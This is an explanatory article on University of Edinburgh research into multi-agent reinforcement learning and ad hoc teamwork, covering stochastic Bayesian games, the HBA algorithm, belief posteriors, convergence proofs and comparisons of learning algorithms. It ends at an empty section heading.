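# University of Edinburgh research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, agent modelling and ad hoc teamwork

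## The problem and the Edinburgh group

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without joint training or prior agreement. An agent is any robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Suppose several countries send rescue robots to the site of an earthquake. A newly arrived robot must quickly start helping the machines already searching the rubble. Different manufacturers built them, the programmers never spoke to one another, and the new robot has no record of which machines can lift a beam or where each will go next. From 2012 onwards, researchers at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, chiefly Stefano Albrecht, Subramanian Ramamoorthy and their students, worked on this problem and on the wider questions of how agents can predict one another and learn together.

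One remedy is to train all the robots together in simulation until they work well as a team, but this requires a developer who has access to every robot and knows the line-up in advance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, an overview of the Edinburgh group's work, Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) note that joint training may be impossible when robots come from different manufacturers or have different bodies and abilities. Even when a developer can train a team, its members may not work well with other robots. For example, one pair of robots trained together may learn to pass each other on the left in narrow corridors, while another pair learns to pass on the right. Each pair works perfectly, but a robot from one pair and a robot from the other will block each other because they learned different conventions.

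### Learning from reward in company

Much of the Edinburgh work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation it can observe. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return.

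Level-based foraging, a grid game devised at Edinburgh, shows what changes when a second agent is present. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) set out the original rules in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. Agents and items of food occupy a rectangular grid, at most one to a cell, and each has a level, which is a positive whole number. On each step, an agent either moves north, east, south or west into a free cell or tries to load an item. One to four agents can load an item together if they are all in cells next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each agent that takes part receives a reward equal to the item's level. On all other steps, an agent loses 0.01. No item is at the edge of the grid or directly beside another item, and the levels of any four agents add up to enough to load any item.

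An agent of level 2 therefore cannot collect an item of level 3 alone. Agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect it together if both are beside it and load at the same time. Suppose the two arrive after nine steps and load on the tenth. Without discounting, each has a return of 3 − 0.09 = 2.91. With γ = 0.9, the value that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used in their simulations, the return is about 1.10, and if the partner arrives ten steps later it falls to about 0.32. The penalty for standing still is tiny compared with the loss from the delay and from the items the waiting agent could have collected elsewhere. Whether waiting is sensible therefore depends almost entirely on where the partner is heading.

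The general form of such a problem is a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states; in foraging, a state records the positions and levels of all agents and remaining items. In each state, every agent picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′, so no agent controls the next state alone. Each agent receives a reward determined by its own reward function.

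Real robots rarely see the whole state, because a wall may hide a teammate or a message may arrive late. This is called partial observability. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) write the extended model with a single function P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the game moves to state s′ and gives each agent its own observation in o. An agent's policy uses the history of that agent's observations, since a single observation may fit several states.

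Multi-agent learning has a further difficulty, even when every agent observes everything. To agent 1, the other agent is part of the environment. The probability that agent 1's action a₁ in state s leads to state s′ is the sum, over all actions a₂ of agent 2, of π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′), where π₂ is agent 2's policy. T stays fixed, but when agent 2 learns, π₂ changes, and so do the apparent effects of agent 1's actions.

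With both agents in place at the level-3 item, the partner tries to load on one step in ten early in training, so loading earns the level-2 agent 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.29 on average. Later the partner loads nine times in ten, and the same action is worth about 2.70. An agent that still relies on its early experience will pass up a good opportunity. The partner is also adapting to the first agent as that agent changes, so each agent's learning alters the behaviour it is trying to learn about. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It also affects ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with strangers. Ahmed and colleagues observed in 2022 that research in this area usually left out teammates who learn or adapt, and that such changes make learning harder for the newcomer.

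### What counts as a good outcome

For a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With several agents, this definition is not enough, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are those Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used, with agent 1's payoff first.

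| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent 1 does better by defecting whatever agent 2 does, getting 5 instead of 3 if agent 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 defects. The same holds for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. It is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played for a single round. It is also Pareto-dominated, which means that another outcome gives at least one agent more and no agent less. Mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 instead of 1. Two learning agents can therefore reach a stable outcome even though another outcome would be better for both.

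How much this matters depends on whose rewards conflict. In a common-reward setting, all agents receive the same reward, so the only difficulty is coordination. In the corridor example, both robots want to get through, and "both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria, so a robot that doesn't know the other has no theoretical reason to expect one over the other. In a purely competitive setting, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Rock-Paper-Scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. A random player averages zero against any opponent. But Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that people who try to play randomly tend to fall into patterns, and an agent that recognises the pattern can average more than zero.

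Mixed-motive settings lie between the two. Examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma and foraging under the original rules. The foraging agents share an interest in clearing the grid, but each receives reward only for the items it helps to load, so two agents may race for an item that either could lift alone.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had a more basic objection to using Nash equilibrium to guide an agent among strangers. It assumes that the others are perfectly rational, or at least that they reason in a compatible way, and a newcomer has no grounds for believing this. They proposed that the agent instead choose the action with the highest expected return given its beliefs about how the others behave. This standard is sensible when the beliefs are good, and much of the later Edinburgh work studies where these beliefs come from and what happens when they are wrong.

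### The challenge of 2010

The problem got its name and usual statement from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, a 2010 challenge to the AI research community by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, Kaminka and two other researchers. They asked for an autonomous agent that can collaborate efficiently and robustly "with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. One of their examples is the rescue robots at the earthquake site. Another is a pick-up game of robot soccer, in which a good newcomer would notice that its side has no goalkeeper and take the position, or go for the ball more often if its teammates were weak. They expected the problem to grow because robots and software would stay in use after their behaviour had become hard to change, as had already happened with business software written in the old language COBOL by the time of the year-2000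 bug.

Until then, developers had tuned the members of a team to one another. Stone and colleagues instead assumed that the designer controls only one agent, the learner, and cannot change its teammates. They proposed a test for comparing two candidates for this role. An evaluator draws a task from some domain, and draws a team that can reach a minimum score on it from a pool of possible teammates. The evaluator replaces a random member with the first candidate, records the team's score, and then does the same with the second candidate. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that domain and pool.

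Stone and colleagues let the candidate agents know the pool of possible teammates, which may be infinite, but not which members they will meet on a given run. The experimenter therefore sets the limits of what counts as "unfamiliar". If an agent does well with five hand-written kinds of teammate, that is evidence that it can work with those five, and perhaps with similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it can work with people or with a robot from another laboratory.

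The first formal results covered a very narrow case. Stone and Kraus, in work that the challenge paper summarises, studied two agents who take turns pulling the arms of a gambling machine with unknown payoffs. One agent knows which of three arms pays best. Its partner can reach only the two worse arms and always pulls whichever has paid more on average so far. The informed agent must decide whether to take the best arm now or pull a worse one to teach its partner something. Stone and Kraus proved when each choice can be right, but they assumed that the informed agent knows exactly how its partner behaves.

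Albrecht and Ramamoorthy objected to such assumptions, and to the assumption that all agents share the same payoffs. They proposed the stochastic Bayesian game, a stochastic game in which each agent's behaviour depends on a private type that the learner does not know. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) dates this model to 2013 and describes it as the first comprehensive theoretical framework for ad hoc teamwork with changing environments and unknown teammates. Each agent has its own payoff function, so the model also covers mixed motives, whereas the bystanders and robots in the 2010 challenge have perfectly aligned goals. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy called their version of the problem ad hoc coordination.

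The Edinburgh research addresses three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The first is training a team together. The designer controls every agent's policy, at least during training, and success is measured by how well that particular team performs. The second is modelling other agents, which means building a component that predicts their actions, goals or other properties from observations. The direct test is how accurate the predictions are, though an accurate prediction is of little use to an agent that cannot act on it. The third is cooperating with strangers. The designer controls only one policy, and success is measured by the return the learner achieves with partners it did not train with. An agent model often helps with this third task, since a robot that predicts its partner's route can plan around it, but a policy may also learn to adapt without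 making explicit predictions.

### People and places

Albrecht earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence in 2011 and a doctorate in 2015, both at Edinburgh. In 2012, while still a student, he and Ramamoorthy had visitors to a Royal Society science exhibition play simple games against their algorithm. After his doctorate he went to Texas to work with Stone, whose challenge had set out the problem. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Welcome to Dr. Stefano Albrecht* records that he held a Feodor Lynen postdoctoral fellowship there. He then returned to Edinburgh as a lecturer and led the Autonomous Agents Research Group in the School of Informatics.

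By 2022 the group was large enough that its overview had seventeen authors. Besides learning in teams and modelling other agents, they worked on single-agent reinforcement learning, autonomous driving, and a method of authentication between computers that should withstand quantum attacks. Two industrial partnerships shaped the applied work. The group worked on driving with Five AI, a British company later linked with Bosch, and on warehouse robots with Dematic, part of KION. Albrecht's web page from his Edinburgh years, *Stefano V. Albrecht*, mentions an industry fellowship with each company and a role leading multi-agent research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The group's funders included British research councils, Google, the American defence research agency DARPA, and the US Office of Naval Research.

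The group has since moved. The University of Edinburgh's *Stefano Albrecht* (2024) still listed him as Reader, a senior academic rank, on 25 October 2024. A year later, the paper by Masters and colleagues, with Albrecht as last author, gave his affiliation as DeepFlow, a London company that works on automating office workflows, so the paper is a DeepFlow result rather than an Edinburgh one. NTU Singapore's *New Faculty at CCDS* lists him as joining Nanyang Technological University as an associate professor in 2026, but does not give the month. The Autonomous Agents Research Group now gives that university as its home and lists agents built on large pre-trained models among its main interests.

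Several people continue related work at Edinburgh. Ramamoorthy signs a call for doctoral applicants, *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Dependable and Deployable AI*, as Chair of Robot Learning and Autonomy and a director of that centre. David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind and an honorary fellow at Edinburgh, has worked closely with Albrecht's group. He advises a doctoral student, Ben Sanati, jointly with Albrecht, Ignacio Carlucho and Amos Storkey. Storkey had earlier written with the group on adapting to new team tasks. Mohan Sridharan, who holds Edinburgh's chair in robot systems, co-wrote the group's 2022 survey of ad hoc teamwork. ML Anthology's *Abel, David* lists a 2026 conference paper by Raul Steleac, Sridharan and Abel on how several agents can discover reusable skills. Sridharan also supervises a doctoral project, SPADS's *Multi-Agent Reasoning and Learning*, which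 is intended for uses including drones and ground vehicles that work with people in disaster rescue.

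## Proofs about reasoning over possible behaviours

A newcomer to a team cannot prepare for every way its partners might behave, because there are infinitely many. It can start with a short list of guesses, compare each one with what the partners actually do, and plan for those that fit. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy turned this idea into an algorithm in 2013. They then asked when the newcomer's beliefs become correct, and when it can finish its task even though every guess is wrong. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gave the first proofs. They presented it at a conference in 2014 and posted it online in 2019. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), a longer journal article, restated the theorems and added new experiments. By then Albrecht was in Texas and Jacob Crandall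 was at the Masdar Institute in the United Arab Emirates, but the theorems come from the earlier Edinburgh paper.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

The proofs use a model called a stochastic Bayesian game, which combines two older models. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi described games in which each player has private information. He called this information the player's type, and assumed that everyone knows which types are possible and how likely each one is. Albrecht and colleagues learned from the game theorist Reinhard Selten that the assumption of known probabilities was controversial at the time. A stochastic Bayesian game adds to Harsanyi's model the changing environment of Shapley's stochastic games, which have no hidden types.

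A stochastic Bayesian game keeps the states, actions and transition function T of Shapley's stochastic games, and marks some states as terminal, meaning the task is complete. Each player i also has a set of possible types, and a type distribution gives the probability of each combination of types. The reward uᵢ(s, a, θᵢ) depends on the state s, the joint action a and the player's own type θᵢ. Each player's policy gives the probability of each of its actions, given its type and the history H of all states and joint actions so far.

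At each step, the players' types are drawn at random from the type distribution, and each player learns only its own type. Play otherwise proceeds as in Shapley's games until it reaches a terminal state.

A type can be thought of as a programme that takes in the whole history and returns action probabilities, so a single type can describe a player that learns, retaliates for earlier actions or forms its own model of the learner. The type distribution is "pure" if it gives one combination of types a probability of 1, which means every player keeps the same type throughout. Otherwise it is "mixed", and a player's type may change from step to step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a mixed distribution to represent people who switch between several simple habits. The learner sees all states and actions and knows T and its own rewards, but not the other players' possible types or the type distribution.

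Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used this model to define two measures of success. Flexibility is the probability that the game reaches a terminal state, averaged over a set of type distributions that represents the partners the learner may meet. A learner that finishes every game with half of its possible partners, and 60% of games with the rest, has a flexibility of 0.8. Efficiency is the expected value of (total reward)^r₁ / (number of steps)^r₂ over the games that finish, where r₁ and r₂ are at least 1 and set the relative importance of reward and time. When both are 1, efficiency is the average reward per step, so the two foraging agents that earned 2.91 each in ten steps have an efficiency of 0.291.

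Unfinished games do not lower efficiency under this definition, so a learner could score well by finishing only the easy ones. Flexibility therefore has to be reported alongside efficiency. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's sampling procedure for estimating efficiency is slightly different because it divides by the number of all games, including failures. Their ad hoc coordination problem is to maximise flexibility and efficiency without knowing the partners' possible types. The problem definition does not specify how to trade one off against the other.

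### Planning against a list of types

Harsanyi's solution was the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy maximises its expected reward given the type distribution and everyone else's policies. A learner that does not know the type distribution cannot compute this equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy kept only the learner's part of the calculation and replaced the unknown distribution with the learner's beliefs.

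They had several reasons for not aiming at equilibrium, besides their doubt that strangers are perfectly rational. An equilibrium prescribes a policy for every player, but the designer controls only one. Many games have several equilibria, and some give the learner much lower rewards than others, so a learner can reach one and still do badly. A Nash equilibrium also may not prescribe sensible actions in situations that arise only after a player deviates from it, and an agent that has just joined strangers will often face such situations. Finally, the economists Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine had shown that players with different initial beliefs can settle on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

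The resulting algorithm is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It is partly named after Richard Bellman, whose equation expresses the value of an action in terms of the value of the states it leads to. HBA starts from a user-supplied list of hypothesised types. An expert can write them by hand, a program can generate them from the rules of the game, or a machine-learning method can extract them from records of past behaviour. Each type also has a prior, the learner's belief in that type before seeing any actions.

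After each step, HBA computes its posterior, the updated belief in each type θ:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, and L(H | θ) is the likelihood, a score for how well type θ fits the partner's actions in history H. The denominator sums over all types θ′ on the list so that the beliefs add up to 1.

HBA then computes the expected return of each of its own actions. With the learner as player 1 and a single partner as player 2, the formula has two parts:

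E(a₁ | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | H, θ) · Q(a₁, a₂ | H)

Q(a₁, a₂ | H) = Σ_s′ T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′) · [u₁(s, (a₁, a₂)) + γ · max_a₁′ E(a₁′ | H′)]

In the first line, π₂(a₂ | H, θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ takes action a₂ after history H, and Q is the expected return once both actions are fixed. The line averages Q over types, weighted by the posterior, and over the actions each type might take. In the second line, s is the current state, s′ a possible next state, u₁ the learner's immediate reward and γ the discount factor. H′ is H extended by the two actions and s′, and a₁′ is the learner's next action. The second line adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, which the first line gives. With several partners, the sum over θ runs over all combinations of their types, and the partners' action probabilities are multiplied together. HBA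 takes the action with the highest expected return and breaks ties at random.

The two lines, written out in full, form a tree of all possible futures. The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner looks ahead, and the computation also rises steeply with the number of players and actions. In practice, the programmer must limit the depth or sample only some of the futures.

The 2013 and 2014 versions of HBA used the current posterior throughout this tree. In the journal article, Albrecht and colleagues updated the posterior along each imagined future, as in the formula above, so that HBA could account for what an action would reveal. For example, a robot that moves to one side of a corridor early may find out whether the other robot gives way, and the move's expected return now includes the benefit of knowing this. HBA therefore needs no separate exploration rule, provided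 that the partner's true type is on the list and the learner looks far enough ahead.

### Three ways to update the belief

The algorithm does not specify the likelihood L, and the choice of L matters. Suppose a partner goes left or right at each step. Type A goes left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.5. The priors are equal, and the learner observes left, left, right.

The usual choice is the product posterior, which multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions. Type A scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and type B scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The belief in A is 0.081 / 0.206, or about 0.39. The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead. Type A scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and type B scores 1.5, so the belief in A is 1.9 / 3.4, or about 0.56.

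The difference comes from the single step to the right. In the product, that step divides the odds of A against B by five, while each step to the left multiplies them by only 1.8. In the sum, it lowers A's score relative to B's by 0.4, exactly as much as each step to the left raises it. The product measures how likely it is that one type produced the whole sequence, so a single unlikely action can greatly lower a type's score. The sum adds each step's contribution separately, so a type that fits most of the steps keeps most of its score.

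The choice of posterior can change what the learner does. Suppose it earns 1 if both agents go left next, 2 if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Under the product posterior, the partner goes left with probability 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.66. Going left is then worth about 0.66 and going right about 0.69, so the learner goes right. Under the sum posterior, the partner goes left with probability about 0.72. Going left is then worth about 0.72 and going right about 0.55, so the learner goes left.

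#### A partner that keeps one type

The product posterior is the right choice when the partner keeps one type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proved that HBA with this posterior learns to predict correctly if the type distribution is pure, the true type is on the list, and every listed type has a prior above zero. For any margin of error ε > 0, there is a time after which the probability that HBA assigns to any possible future course of play is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true probability.

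Albrecht and Ramamoorthy took the core of this result from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), in which the economists Kalai and Lehrer studied players with Bayesian beliefs in an infinitely repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer required "absolute continuity", meaning that a player gives some probability to every event that can really happen. A list of types meets this requirement if it contains the true type and every type has a positive prior. Kalai and Lehrer's game has no changing states, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added an imaginary player, "nature", whose actions are the state transitions. This turns a game with many states into one with a single state, where the older theorem applies.

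Such a result should hold because the probability that the learner assigned in advance to everything it has observed is at least the true type's prior times the probability of those observations under the true type. If the prior is 0.1, the learner's probability is always at least a tenth of the probability under the true type, however long the game lasts. Persistent errors in the learner's forecasts would eventually push it below a tenth.

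A learner can predict its partner's behaviour correctly without identifying the partner's type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' counterexamples, the partner cooperates as long as the learner does. After the learner defects, the partner switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. Suppose the priors are equal and the partner switches after the first defection. The posterior for the second type rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types always defect from then on, so the learner predicts every later action correctly but never finds out which type it met.

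#### A partner that changes

The product posterior can become undefined when types change. For example, one type might always play action A and another always action B, with chance picking between them at every step. Once the learner has seen both actions, each type has a likelihood of zero, and the posterior is zero divided by zero. The posterior can also fail less visibly. If the left-right partner switches at random between its two types, it goes left 70% of the time. After 70 steps to the left and 30 to the right, the product posterior puts the odds of type A below one in a thousand, so the learner is almost certain that it faces type B, which goes left only half the time.

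Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced the sum posterior in 2013 to deal with changing types. Their version could give recent actions more weight than old ones, so that a type could quickly regain probability. The unweighted sum works for the partner that alternates at random between always-A and always-B, because each type gains one point for each step on which it was active. But it can be wrong even when the partner never changes. If the partner always plays A, and the list also contains a type that picks A or B at random, the true type gains 1 point per step and the random type gains 0.5. The posterior settles on 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. The error is worse with the left-right types. However long the learner watches, its belief in type A ends up between 0.50 (if the partner is always B) and about 0.62 (if it is always A).

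Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proved that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution, pure or mixed, if the true types are on the list and both average overlap and average stochasticity fall to zero over time. Average overlap measures the extent to which several types on the list would have taken the same observed actions. Average stochasticity measures how random the types' choices are, from 0 for types that choose each action with certainty to 1 for types that choose uniformly. After left, left, right, the two left-right types have an overlap of about 0.57 and a stochasticity of 0.6, so the theorem does not apply to them.

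The authors defend both conditions. Learning agents usually explore at random early on and become more predictable later, which lowers stochasticity. The authors argue that overlap should be low by design, since two types that nearly always act alike waste computing time. This second argument is weaker. In their own foraging simulations, one type went to the closest item and another to the closest item it could lift alone. These two types will often walk the same way, but the difference between them matters a great deal to a partner deciding whether to help.

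#### Partners whose types depend on one another

Both posteriors treat the partners separately, so they can miss correlations between the partners' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give an example with three players, of whom the learner is player 1. Players 2 and 3 each have two possible types, always-A and always-B. At every step they are randomly assigned opposite types, with both arrangements equally likely. The types never overlap and involve no randomness, so the sum posterior for each partner converges to the correct probability of 0.5 for each type. But the learner then multiplies these probabilities, which gives 0.25 for each of the four pairings. The true values are 0.5 for each of the two mixed pairings and 0 for the two matching ones. The learner therefore expects its partners to choose the same action half the time, although they always choose different actions.

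The correlated posterior solves this by scoring combinations of types. At each step, it multiplies the probabilities that a combination's types assign to the partners' observed actions, then sums these products over time. In the example, the two matching pairings always score zero, and the mixed ones share the belief equally. Its convergence theorem requires the same conditions as the sum posterior's and covers distributions in which the partners' types depend on one another.

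The computation needed for the correlated posterior grows exponentially with the number of players. With four partners and ten types for each, the sum posterior keeps 40 scores and the correlated posterior keeps 10,000. The programme can save time by calculating each type's action probabilities once and reusing them, but the number of combinations stays the same.

### Completing the task with wrong types

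All these convergence results assume that the list contains the partner's true type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledged that this assumption makes the problem easier than the one they set out to solve, and they separately analysed what happens when the list is wrong. In that analysis, the learner receives a reward of 1 for completing the task by reaching a terminal state, and 0 otherwise.

Wrong types can be harmless. Suppose a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner's task is to match the partner's action once. The learner's list contains a type that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second step, so the learner finishes by then. If the only type on the list instead alternates starting with right, the learner chooses the opposite of its partner's action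 every time and never succeeds, though it expects to at each step.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call such a list critical. More exactly, a list is critical if the learner can enter a set of unfinished states and never leave, even though in each state some action has a real chance of leading to completion and the learner believes that some action does. They suggest adding a type that learns from the partner's observed actions. If this type eventually becomes accurate, the learner's belief shifts to it and the learner escapes those states.

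They compared the real learner with an ideal one that always knows its partners' present and future types, to find out how much inaccuracy is tolerable. They defined four guarantees, each stronger than the last.

| What the ideal learner can do | What the real learner can then also do | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task with some positive probability | Complete it with some positive probability | The list is not critical, and the real learner takes only actions that could truly lead to completion |
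| Complete the task with certainty | Complete it with certainty | The list is not critical, and the real learner moves only to states that the ideal learner might also enter |
| Complete the task with at least probability p | Complete it with at least probability p | The list is not critical, and the real learner takes only actions that the ideal learner might take |
| Complete the task within t steps with at least probability p | Do the same within the same t steps | A probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two processes |

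The third guarantee is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor below 1, even the ideal learner may prefer a fast, risky route to a slow, safe one. It can then value two actions equally even though they differ in their chance of success, so the two learners' probabilities of completion are guaranteed only to lie within the same limits.

Probabilistic bisimulation, which Larsen and Skou introduced in 1991, is a way of showing that two random processes are equivalent for some purpose. Here it sorts the states into classes. Both processes must start in the same class, finished states may share a class only with other finished states, and from any class both processes must have the same probability of moving to each of the other classes. At every step, both are then equally likely to be in any given class, and so equally likely to have completed the task. The two learners need not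 take the same actions. If two routes around a pile of rubble are mirror images, a learner with wrong types may go left where the ideal learner goes right, and still arrive as fast and as often.

This is useful because efficient model-checking algorithms can already look for bisimulations automatically, so a developer could use one to check a list of types before putting a robot to work. The check is seriously limited, as Albrecht and colleagues recognise, because it requires the partners' true types, which define the ideal process. A developer can run it against partners whose programs are available, but not against real strangers. When partners respond to the whole history, the proof treats the relevant parts of that history as part of the state, which can make the number of states to check enormous. The guarantees also do not cover how much reward the learner collects on the way, which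 Albrecht and colleagues left for later work.

### Beliefs, returns and partners that also reason

The posterior does not show whether the true type is missing from the list, because it only compares the listed types with one another. If a partner always goes right, a learner with the two left-right types will soon hold a belief close to 1 in type B, even though type B predicts the partner's action only half the time. Albrecht and colleagues therefore developed a separate statistical test for wrong types.

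Even a complete list of types and correct predictions do not ensure a high return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, repeated indefinitely with γ = 0.9, suppose the learner considers two types of partner. The first always cooperates, and the second cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever. The learner's prior for the second type is 0.6. Cooperating forever earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 against either type. Defecting forever earns 50 against the first and 14 against the second, which averages 28.4. The learner therefore cooperates. Both types cooperate in response, so its belief never changes. If the partner is in fact the first type, the learner predicts every move correctly but earns 30 instead of the 50 it could have earned by defecting.

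The example contradicts a 2013 claim by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy that HBA achieves optimal efficiency if its list covers the partners' types and these always learn the same thing from the same history. Their argument assumed that the learner eventually knows the true types, which their later counterexample shows need not happen. The learner's initial beliefs also matter here, and the journal article includes experiments on the effect of priors. The convergence theorems apply only in the limit. They do not give a number of steps after which predictions are good enough, which is a large gap for a rescue robot that works beside a stranger for ten minutes. Both papers list such bounds as an open problem.

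It is harder to ensure that the list includes the partner's true type when the partner reasons in a similar way. In 2013 Albrecht and Ramamoorthy showed that if every player uses HBA, and each player's list contains the others' true types, play converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the economist John Nachbar had already found an obstacle to meeting such conditions in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). He proved that in many infinitely repeated games, players who optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a policy that the other was certain would not occur.

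*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003, a working paper published in revised form in 2005) extends the result to players who optimise only approximately and may randomise. It shows that three properties cannot hold together in a large class of games: each player would learn to predict any policy it considers possible, each player has a best response among the policies its opponent considers possible, and the players' beliefs are diverse enough.

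In one of Nachbar's examples, two players each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each can learn this probability if the belief is true. But both players keep updating their estimates and responding to them, so neither plays heads with a fixed probability, and both beliefs are false. The general proof gives each policy an "evil twin", an opposing policy chosen so that a player who learned to predict it would find that their own policy was no longer the best. If beliefs are diverse enough to include the twins, no policy that the opponent considers possible can be optimal.

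A single HBA learner can still do well with a partner whose programme is on its list, because Nachbar's theorem concerns players who predict and optimise against each other. But in the games the theorem covers, two HBA learners with rich and varied lists will generally act in ways that neither list contains, so the 2013 result will not apply to them. Albrecht and colleagues cite Nachbar's work as a reason to study what happens when the types on the list are wrong.

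Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, later showed that to converge to equilibrium, players need only be able to learn each other's optimal play, not every policy they consider possible. They can do this in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies, including coordination games, the most relevant to teamwork, where players mainly need to settle on the same convention.

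## Experiments with hand-written models of other agents

Theorems about behaviour in the limit do not show how well a learner performs in its first hundred steps, or with partners that are still learning themselves. Experiments can address both questions, but only for the games and partners tested. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran their first comparison in 2012, before they had proved any theorems. Until then, researchers had mostly tested learning algorithms in teams of identical agents, and ad hoc teamwork methods with teammates whose behaviour never changed.

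### Five learning algorithms in mixed teams

In *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012) put five existing algorithms into mixed teams in which every member kept learning. Two model the other players. Joint Action Learning (JAL) counts how often each partner takes each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Conditional Joint Action Learning (CJAL) keeps a separate count for each of its own actions, so it can detect that a partner tends to cooperate when CJAL does. The other three have no such model. WoLF-PHC ("Win or Learn Fast" with policy hill-climbing) gradually shifts its action probabilities towards actions with higher payoffs, and shifts them faster when it is losing. Modified regret matching (RegMat) favours actions that would have earned higher payoffs in the past. Nash Q-Learning (NashQ) learns every player's payoffs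 and then plays a Nash equilibrium, whatever the others do.

The games were repeated matrix games, which use the same payoff table in every round. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Both players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of these games and different favourites in the other 57. Each pair of algorithms played each game 50 times, with 100,000 rounds per play. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added 500 random three-player games, using a version of the test that Stone and colleagues had proposed.

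In the last fifth of each play, they recorded each algorithm's average payoff, whether its action probabilities had settled, the team's welfare (the sum of payoffs) and its fairness (the product of payoffs, which is 9 for payoffs of 3 and 3 but 8 for 4 and 2). They also recorded how often play ended close to a Nash equilibrium, a Pareto optimum (an outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse), the highest possible welfare and the highest possible fairness. The table gives averages over the three sets of games, with payoff as a percentage of the maximum.

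| | Payoff | Nash equilibrium | Pareto optimum | Highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 82.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| CJAL | 82.6% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.1% | 91.0% | 80.1% | 70.2% |
| RegMat | 81.7% | 91.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| NashQ | 82.6% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 71.4% |

Payoffs differed by less than one percentage point, and the differences were not statistically significant in the conflict games or the three-player games. CJAL reached Pareto optima most often and Nash equilibria least often. The Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the 57 conflict games, helps explain this because its only single-round equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, so an algorithm that does well on one measure in that game must do badly on the other.

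Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore found no clear winner and concluded that the choice of algorithm depends on the task. Robots that should use similar amounts of energy need a fair outcome, while a trading program among agents that may deceive it is safer with an equilibrium. They saw a hint in favour of modelling other agents, because JAL and CJAL beat WoLF-PHC and RegMat in the 21 games without conflict. But the comparison measures the algorithms' results after tens of thousands of rounds, and a newcomer to a rescue team does not have that much time to learn.

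### HBA among foragers

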